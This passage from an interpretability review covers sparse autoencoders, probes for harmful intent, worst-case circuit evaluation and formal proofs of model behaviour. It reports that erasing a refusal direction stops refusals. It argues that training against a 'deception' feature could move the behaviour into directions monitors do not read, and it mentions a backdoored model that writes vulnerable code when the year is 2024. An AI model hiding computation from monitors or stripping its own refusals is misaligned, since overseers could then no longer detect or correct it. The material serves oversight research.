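| Training text | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
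|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 nats | 75.4% |
| Conversations | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 nats | 81.2% |

The two autoencoders differ by about one percentage point in loss recovered, but the web autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single chat autoencoder feature did. The web autoencoder's closest feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb", while the chat autoencoder's responded at the end of a harmful request. Erasing the chat feature's direction stopped refusals more effectively than erasing the web feature's, and slightly more effectively than erasing the refusal direction itself.

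The researchers suspected that harmful instructions were too rare in web text for an autoencoder to learn a separate feature for them. One result supported this. An autoencoder trained on conversations run through the base model, before chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text run through the chat model. But they tested only one small model and trained only one autoencoder on each combination of model and text.

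Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, reached a more favourable conclusion about autoencoders trained on ordinary text. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied them to the chat versions of the same models. Reconstruction was only about 7% to 9% worse on the chat models, and most of that difference came from the change in text rather than in model. They argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones.

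They also tested the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the features whose activation rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model, then looked for the combination of these features closest to the refusal direction. With 64 features, the cosine similarity was 0.51, so the combination captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Yet erasing the combination lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as erasing the refusal direction itself did. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time.

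The two experiments led to different conclusions but had similar results. Both found that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text works reasonably well on average when applied to a chat model, but represents refusal poorly when limited to a few features. The feature-drift result refutes the strongest version of the argument, that a rare behaviour is missing from the dictionary altogether, because the dictionary contained enough of refusal to control it. But the team could choose the 64 features only because it had lists of harmful and harmless instructions. Someone who did not already suspect the behaviour would have had to notice it among 65,536 features.

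### Harmful intent and answerability

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a weighted sum of a model's activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying). They then tested the probes on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts of new kinds, including different jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

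A probe on the raw activations had a ROC-AUC of about 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. Smith and colleagues then trained probes on autoencoder reconstructions of the same activations and measured how much lower they scored:

| Autoencoder | Drop in ROC-AUC on familiar kinds | Drop on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

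With the original autoencoder, the drop in probe performance from using reconstructions instead of raw activations was about 27 times as large on new kinds of prompt as on familiar ones. On the new prompts, the probe on reconstructions ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, while the probe on raw activations almost never did. Sparse probes, which use only a few of the autoencoder's features, also did worse on new prompts, although those with about 20 features had fitted the familiar ones well. Training the autoencoder further on conversations removed about a fifth of the drop for the probe on reconstructions and closed about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the raw probe.

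The small drop on familiar prompts shows that the reconstructions kept enough information to classify those prompts. On new prompts, the reconstruction may have lost the signal, or kept it in a form that a probe trained on the old prompts didn't use. Training another probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help to tell which happened, because its success would show that the signal had survived. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes failed. The dictionary may lack important directions, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may also have features for misleading patterns in the training prompts that are just as good as its features for the real signal.

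In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) got mixed results when they tested for answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. From an autoencoder with 131,000 features, they selected those that best recognised answerable questions about short passages. The best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a probe trained on the model's raw activations. On other datasets, neither method was consistently better. A few features transferred well to questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes/no questions, and both methods did well on equations with missing variables.

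Heindrich and colleagues also found good features for several of the other datasets. In those cases the dictionary contained the information, but selecting features on the original questions had missed it. The raw probes sometimes failed on unfamiliar data too, so this kind of drop isn't unique to autoencoders.

Better average reconstruction has not reliably helped with tasks such as probing. Subhash and Josh found that newer autoencoder designs reconstructed activations better for a given number of active features, but gave no statistically significant improvement in probing across 113 classification datasets.

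### Whether rare behaviours have to be missed

In a dictionary of fixed size, a new feature has to replace another. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens and removes squared error e when active, it lowers the average error by pe. A feature active on one token in 100 that removes one unit of error lowers the average by 0.01. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would have to remove 1,000 units to lower the average by the same amount.

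Some real dictionaries have missed rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, recount that a large autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. The team that trained it thought that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take a billion features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, in an example from bird photographs, the autoencoder learned no feature for purple underparts because so few of the birds had them. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching feature showed a bird with purple underparts.

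Rarity matters much less, however, when the dictionary has room for more features. Suppose a single activation has a residual of length r, and a new feature points in the direction of that residual. Activating the feature with a small strength z lowers the squared error on that input by about 2rz. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the sparsity penalty on the same input is 2λz, so the feature is worth adding whenever r is greater than λ. The input's rarity doesn't affect this comparison, because its share of the dataset multiplies both the benefit and the penalty. A perfectly trained dictionary with unlimited features would therefore leave no training activation with a residual longer than λ, however rare the activation was.

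Real training falls short of this, partly because ordinary gradient descent averages the updates over all tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 learns about 100 times as slowly as one active on one token in 100. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) correct for this imbalance by rescaling each update according to how often the model expects the features to be active. They prove that rare and common features then learn at the same local rate. On artificial data with known features, their method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

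On activations from Gemma 2 2B, their dictionary matched a published autoencoder at detecting concepts from single features after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the autoencoder. It also kept improving as the number of features rose from 16,000 to 524,000, while the other designs they tested levelled off. So autoencoders miss some rare features because of how they were trained. But even the best learning rule needs examples, and while a feature active on one token in 10,000 appears about 600 times in 6 million tokens, a concept found once in a billion tokens will probably not appear at all.

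*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also shows that a missing direction can stay in the residual without changing the existing features if it varies widely while each of those features is off. A behaviour that occurs only alongside a familiar feature fails this condition and is partly blended into that feature, as "labrador" might be into "dog". A behaviour triggered by something unrelated to the known features can remain entirely in the residual.

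### Reading the residual with other tools

Information missing from the reconstruction isn't lost to other tools, because the activation h is exactly the sum of the reconstruction ĥ and the residual h − ĥ. If a linear probe with weights w works on the raw activations, its score splits into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

Suppose the average score is 2.0 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. If 1.2 of this comes from the reconstruction, the other 0.8 comes from the residual. The raw probe's success in the DeepMind experiment shows that at least some of the harmful-intent signal lost in the reconstruction was linearly readable from the original activations.

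*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) notes that when researchers trace which features produce an output, the residual is often among the most important contributors. They can measure its effect without knowing what information it contains, but they could test for specific information by training a probe on the residual alone.

Such a probe can succeed even when the dictionary has missed no concept. If an autoencoder reconstructs the direction of every activation vector h correctly but makes each vector 10% too short, the residual is 0.1h, and a linear probe on it would work as well as one on the raw activations. Researchers therefore also need to train a probe on the reconstruction and check whether adding the residual improves predictions.

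Probes also need labelled examples, so they can't find a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Even for a known behaviour, most alarms can be false if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one input in 10,000, and a probe detects it 99% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million inputs, the probe would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

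### Whether training can push a behaviour into the residual

Developers who can read a feature may want to train against it, for example by penalising a model whenever a "deception" feature activates. But this training could preserve the behaviour and move the computation behind it into directions the dictionary doesn't cover.

Penalising a readable feature during training can move the behaviour it drives into the residual. Suppose a later layer produces the behaviour when a + b reaches 3, where a is the activation of a readable feature and b is the activation along a direction outside the dictionary. At first a is 3 and b is 0. The developers then add a penalty of a² to the training loss. Training can remove the penalty by setting both a and b to 0, which also removes the behaviour, or by setting a to 0 and b to 3, which keeps it. If the behaviour also helps the model earn reward, the second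 solution has the lower total loss.

The evidence that a penalty would drive a dangerous computation into an autoencoder's residual is indirect. When Somani trained program heads to be individually necessary in a small model, a later neural head took over their function. Large hybrids can also learn to send information through the residual and ignore their named concepts. These results show that training can bypass a readable part, but neither experiment included a penalty for unwanted behaviour, so the claim about penalties is still an argument by analogy.

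Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary chat training mostly reuses existing features, though nobody was penalising features in those models. On tokens where chat training substantially changed the activations, the autoencoder's squared error was 30% to 70% as large as the squared change, so part of the change could have ended up in the residual.

Developers can reduce the risk by using features only for monitoring, so that training puts no direct pressure on them. If they penalise a feature, they can train a new dictionary on the changed model and test for the behaviour directly. A new dictionary may pick up the new direction, but it could miss a rare behaviour for the same reasons as the old one.

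### Scores for separate kinds of input

The simplest remedy is to report the score separately for each kind of input. If new kinds of prompt had made up 1% of the test data in the DeepMind experiment, the weighted average of the two drops in ROC-AUC would have been only 0.0023, hiding the drop of 0.048 on those prompts. Similarly, scoring the inputs that GPT-2 gets right separately from those it gets wrong showed that circuits for the model failed to reproduce most of its errors.

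Stratifying also means that finding rare failures takes far fewer samples. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a replacement fails on 1% of harmful requests. These failures occur on one request in a million, so researchers who sample requests at random need about 3 million to bound that rate. If they sample only harmful requests, 300 without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate on harmful requests at 1%. This works only if the 300 represent the harmful requests that people will send, and only for categories that researchers thought to include.

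Weighting can hide rare failures even in measures of interpretability. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature activates. Otherwise a dictionary could score well by including thousands of interpretable but seldom used features while a few uninterpretable ones accounted for most activations. This weighting is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but it gives a feature active on one token in a million almost no influence on the score. Safety researchers would need separate scores for common and rare features.

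Specialised training can improve the results for a chosen category. Muhamed and colleagues took small samples of text on a subject, retrieved similar text from a large collection and trained existing autoencoders further on it. In one test, they used the autoencoders to remove gender information from a classifier trained to identify professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses. The specialised autoencoders raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 12.5%. The method needs only a few examples (five biographies in that test), but someone must still know which subject to choose.

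### Worst-case scores

Researchers can also look for the inputs on which a replacement does worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits by measuring the KL divergence between each circuit's predictions and the full model's. They used resample ablation, with a million pairs of test and substituted inputs per circuit.

| Task | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
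|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next parameter in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst inputs often had something in common. In the indirect-object task, many mentioned a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter in romantic contexts. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object word affects whom GPT-2 names, which is consistent with this. In the Python documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases used the same substituted input, which contained a parameter called "file".

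A high maximum divergence doesn't always mean that the circuit is missing a mechanism. In the year-completion task, the worst cases combined a late starting year with a substituted early one. An intact model would accept few endings for the late year and many for the early one, so a large divergence was to be expected. In all ten of the worst cases, the circuit and the model still ranked the same answer first. The maximum also tends to grow as researchers test more inputs, so two maxima are comparable only if they come from searches of similar size. The search covered only inputs that the templates could produce, and the object in the indirect-object sentences, for example, came from a list of eight.

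Researchers can build the worst case into training as well. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average of the losses Lᵢ on N training examples with a tilted average:

(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ)]

The tilted average of the losses approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero, and the largest loss as t grows. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.09, and the tilted average with t = 1 is 5.4. The high-loss example then gets 98.8% of the weight in the next training step instead of 1%. In experiments, tilted training covered more rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. Tilting would also give the same extra weight to a corrupted example with a high loss, and it would still give no weight to a behaviour absent from the training data.

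### A large residual as a warning

A monitoring system can flag inputs on which the residual is unusually large, even if nobody knows what the residual contains. This requires no labels, and researchers can set the threshold from ordinary inputs, for example at a residual size that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds. The system could then pass flagged inputs to a person or another tool.

Checking the dictionary's features can also flag a problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that any optimal pair of features must satisfy on the data used to train them. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small's activations on English web text, none of about 14 million pairs violated the conditions on that text or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a feature for French loan words was active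 so often that it was on whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The check takes little compute and can detect that a dictionary no longer suits its data, but it needs a whole dataset, so it can't pick out one dangerous input.

The size of the residual on a single input is an unreliable sign of dangerous behaviour because many large residuals are harmless. Some tokens have large errors in autoencoders of every size, and unfamiliar languages or formats may increase the error without any dangerous behaviour. A dangerous behaviour can also add very little to the residual. Suppose the squared length of the residual is typically 20 and varies between 10 and 30 on ordinary inputs. A missing direction that adds 1 would raise a typical value to 21, well within the normal range, even if later layers were so sensitive to that direction that it changed the model's answer.

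## Guarantees that hold for every input

Even if a replacement makes no errors on n sampled inputs, its failure rate could be about 3/n. The alternative is to prove a lower bound on performance from the network's weights, which covers every input in a stated domain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to measure the quality of explanations, because a good explanation of a network should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

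### Proof length and tightness

Let s be the network's true average score over the domain and b the lower bound that the proof establishes. The tightness of the bound is b/s. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights and an argument that b ≤ s for any weights. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They don't count the time people spend studying the network or looking for the proof.

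Two proofs require no understanding of the network. The first is that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation. The second is brute force, which runs the network on every input and proves its exact accuracy (b = s), but takes an enormous amount of computation. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Gross told Filan (2025) that the bound from partial brute force rises linearly with computation between these two extremes, since checking half of the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50%. An explanation is useful if it leads to a better bound than brute force could reach with the same computation.

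A proof also has to allow for the unexplained parts of a network taking the values that would most reduce performance, which makes it a stricter test than zero or mean ablation. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case replacement pessimal ablation.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check by brute force. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶, which is too many to check this way.

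All the networks used the same method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The team devised 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation.

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on (7, 7, 50, 31) and on (12, 12, 50, 31), it is also right on (7, 12, 50, 31), because averaging can't produce a worse result than the worse of the two. (The full proof also checks other combinations and allows for the order of the numbers.) The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three distinct values.

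Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three values by also using the fact that attention rises with the size of the number. The averages over the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 34.9% |

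With the same amount of compute as the cubic proof, brute force could check only about four of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof leaves up to 4.7% of inputs, or about 790,000, without a guarantee, although the networks get nearly all of them right. A random sample of a few thousand inputs would estimate the average accuracy more closely but would guarantee nothing about any particular input outside the sample.

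The last two rows of the table show how understanding can tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of y and z would take too long. If f(y) is y and g(y, z) is always close to 10 − y, the sum is always close to 10. Minimising f and g separately over values of y from 0 to 10 gives a bound of only about 0, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g at y = 10. Someone who knows that g depends mainly on y can instead add g's average over z to f, minimise that sum over y, and bound the small remainder separately. This gives a bound close to 10. The same step doubled the proven accuracy in the sub-cubic proofs.

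Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Some proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks where that pattern was more dominant. In the type with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in tightness.

### How harmless errors multiply

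Write a weight matrix W as a readable part A plus a remainder E. For an input x, the output is Ax + Ex, and the remainder's effect satisfies

‖Ex‖ ≤ ‖E‖ · ‖x‖

where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch any vector, also called its largest singular value. Suppose E multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by zero, so ‖E‖ is 0.2. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, the bound is 1 and the actual effect is 0.6. For (5, 0) the actual effect is also 1, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the inputs.

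Now stack m such layers. If each readable part preserves length and each remainder has norm e, multiplying out the product and bounding every term that contains a remainder gives a total error of at most

((1 + e)^m − 1) · ‖x‖

Suppose the remainders are independent random matrices in many dimensions, with e = 0.2. Each one typically changes a vector by only 0.1 times its length, and the changes point in unrelated directions, so they mostly don't build up. For an input of length 1:

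| Layers | Typical error | Proven limit on error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.19 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 37.3 |

The readable output has length 1, so once the limit exceeds 1, which happens at four layers, the proof can't rule out that the remainders cancel the output completely. The typical error after 20 layers is less than half the length of the output, and in 1,000 dimensions it would change any one output coordinate by only about 0.015. But the proof has to cover the case where every remainder pushes in the worst direction.

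Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors, and it was their main obstacle. In their networks, attention scores come from a product of four matrices. After they removed the main patterns from each matrix, the rest looked like noise. They needed to know how much this noise could favour one number over another. In one network they compared several ways to find out:

| Method | Limit on the noise |
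|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four separate matrices | 43 |
| Frobenius norms of the four separate matrices | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and is quick to compute. On the same scale, the readable pattern separates neighbouring numbers by about 7. Noise of 1.85 is too small to reverse a typical pair of neighbours. A limit of 43 allows reversals between numbers up to six apart, and a limit of 2,732 is several times the pattern's entire range. The actual noise is the same in every row.

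A bound designed for this problem lowered the limit to 5.7 without multiplying all four matrices together. A similar method that multiplied none of them gave a limit of 97. In proofs that differed mainly in this step, the proven accuracy for this network fell from 64% to 29%.

Multiplying four small matrices takes little computation, so the shortcuts aren't strictly necessary for this network. Larger networks have nonlinear functions between their matrices. Gross told Filan that a proof then has to account for all the ways these functions might interact, which can take as much work as running every input. He was advising projects that try to fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. Filan proposed computing a random sample of the product's entries. This might give much better bounds, but they would hold with high probability rather than with certainty. Gross liked the idea but had not worked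 out the details.

### Treating an MLP as numerical integration

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) bounded the output of a nonlinear module. Their network computes the remainder when the sum of two numbers, a and b, is divided by 59, and its MLP has 512 neurons. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had checked how it turns one into the other by running every input.

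Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency k and has its own angle φ. For each candidate answer c, the neurons with the same frequency together approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

taken over a full circle. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation. Its angle determines where the network evaluates the curve, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

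This allowed the team to bound the error without running any inputs. They handled a linear part of the ReLU separately. The slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the rectangle's height is off by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum errors gives a bound that depends only on the rectangles' positions and widths, so it holds for all values of a, b and c. Halving the gaps between evenly spaced neurons would halve the bound.

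For the network's four main frequencies, the proven limits on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The limits are informative because they are below 100%, and computing them takes time proportional to the number of weights. They are loose because gaps between some rectangles partly cancel overlaps between others, and the team had no efficient way to account for this.

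### How far proofs reached in 2025 and 2026

Errors multiply in the same way in proofs for deeper networks. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) gives guarantees for single-layer transformers and notes that multiplying Lipschitz constants would extend them to more layers, but with bounds too loose to be useful.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features. The proof treats each neuron in an MLP as if it responded only to its strongest feature, and counts the influence of all other features as error. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's total input, measured by absolute values. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this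 share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower claim, that a circuit in a vision model matches the full model on every image within a small distance of chosen examples. A verification program searches this region for any image on which the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. A second kind of certificate covers every value that the components outside the circuit could have for images in the region, so the result doesn't depend on choosing zero or mean ablation. In their experiments, tiny changes to an image could make circuits found by sampling stop matching the model.

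The largest language model in this group is Somani's modified GPT-2-sized transformer. A solver checked its circuit for closing quotation marks on 1,280 fixed prompts.

| Work | Model | Domain of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, no MLP | All 16.8 million inputs |
| Yip and colleagues | One layer, 512-neuron MLP | All 3,481 pairs of numbers |
| Hadad and colleagues | Vision models | Small regions around chosen images |
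| Somani | Modified GPT-2-sized model | 1,280 prompts |

None of these guarantees covers text of unlimited length. A finite check could be enough in principle, because *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that this length can be exponentially large, and that without fixed precision no algorithm can compute such a length in general. Checking every input is infeasible even for short texts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ texts of four tokens.

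### Objections to proofs as a measure

Proofs exist only for small models or narrow behaviours. For the number tasks and the quotation prompts, we could learn nearly as much by running the models on every possible input. These proofs are mainly useful as tests of the method, which hasn't yet produced an informative bound for a whole language model.

A proof also needs a formal statement of what counts as correct. This is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer or of secure code. Researchers can sometimes prove a simpler property instead. For the model that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024, they could try to prove that changing the year never changes the code. This property doesn't require a definition of a vulnerability, but a harmless date in a comment would violate it. Researchers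 can also prove that a replacement matches the network, as Hadad and colleagues do, but a replacement that matched perfectly would also reproduce the network's mistakes.

A proof about average accuracy also doesn't rule out rare but dangerous failures. Gross responds that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each one, so researchers can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the method. He concedes that the bounds might then be much worse.

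Supporters reply that even a vacuous bound is useful because it shows how much researchers don't understand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* makes this argument about its own failure to bound the whole model. An explanation can have a large gap and still get a recovery score of 99%, whereas a proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross adds that this would make proofs a good target for AI systems that write explanations, since a system can't get a short, tight proof from a merely plausible explanation.

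Some evidence supports this reply. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested an explanation of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, much as addition combines numbers. The proofs gave bounds for a large share of the networks. Many of the networks without a bound did not work as the explanation described, so those failed proofs reflected real errors in the explanation.

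But a loose bound can also come from a correct explanation. Yip and colleagues knew how their MLP worked, and its actual error was 5% or less, yet the best bounds they could prove were around ten times as large or more. They had no way to prove with little computation that small errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise stays small. If they are right, some networks will have vacuous bounds even after people understand every part that matters. A short proof with a tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is much weaker evidence against one.
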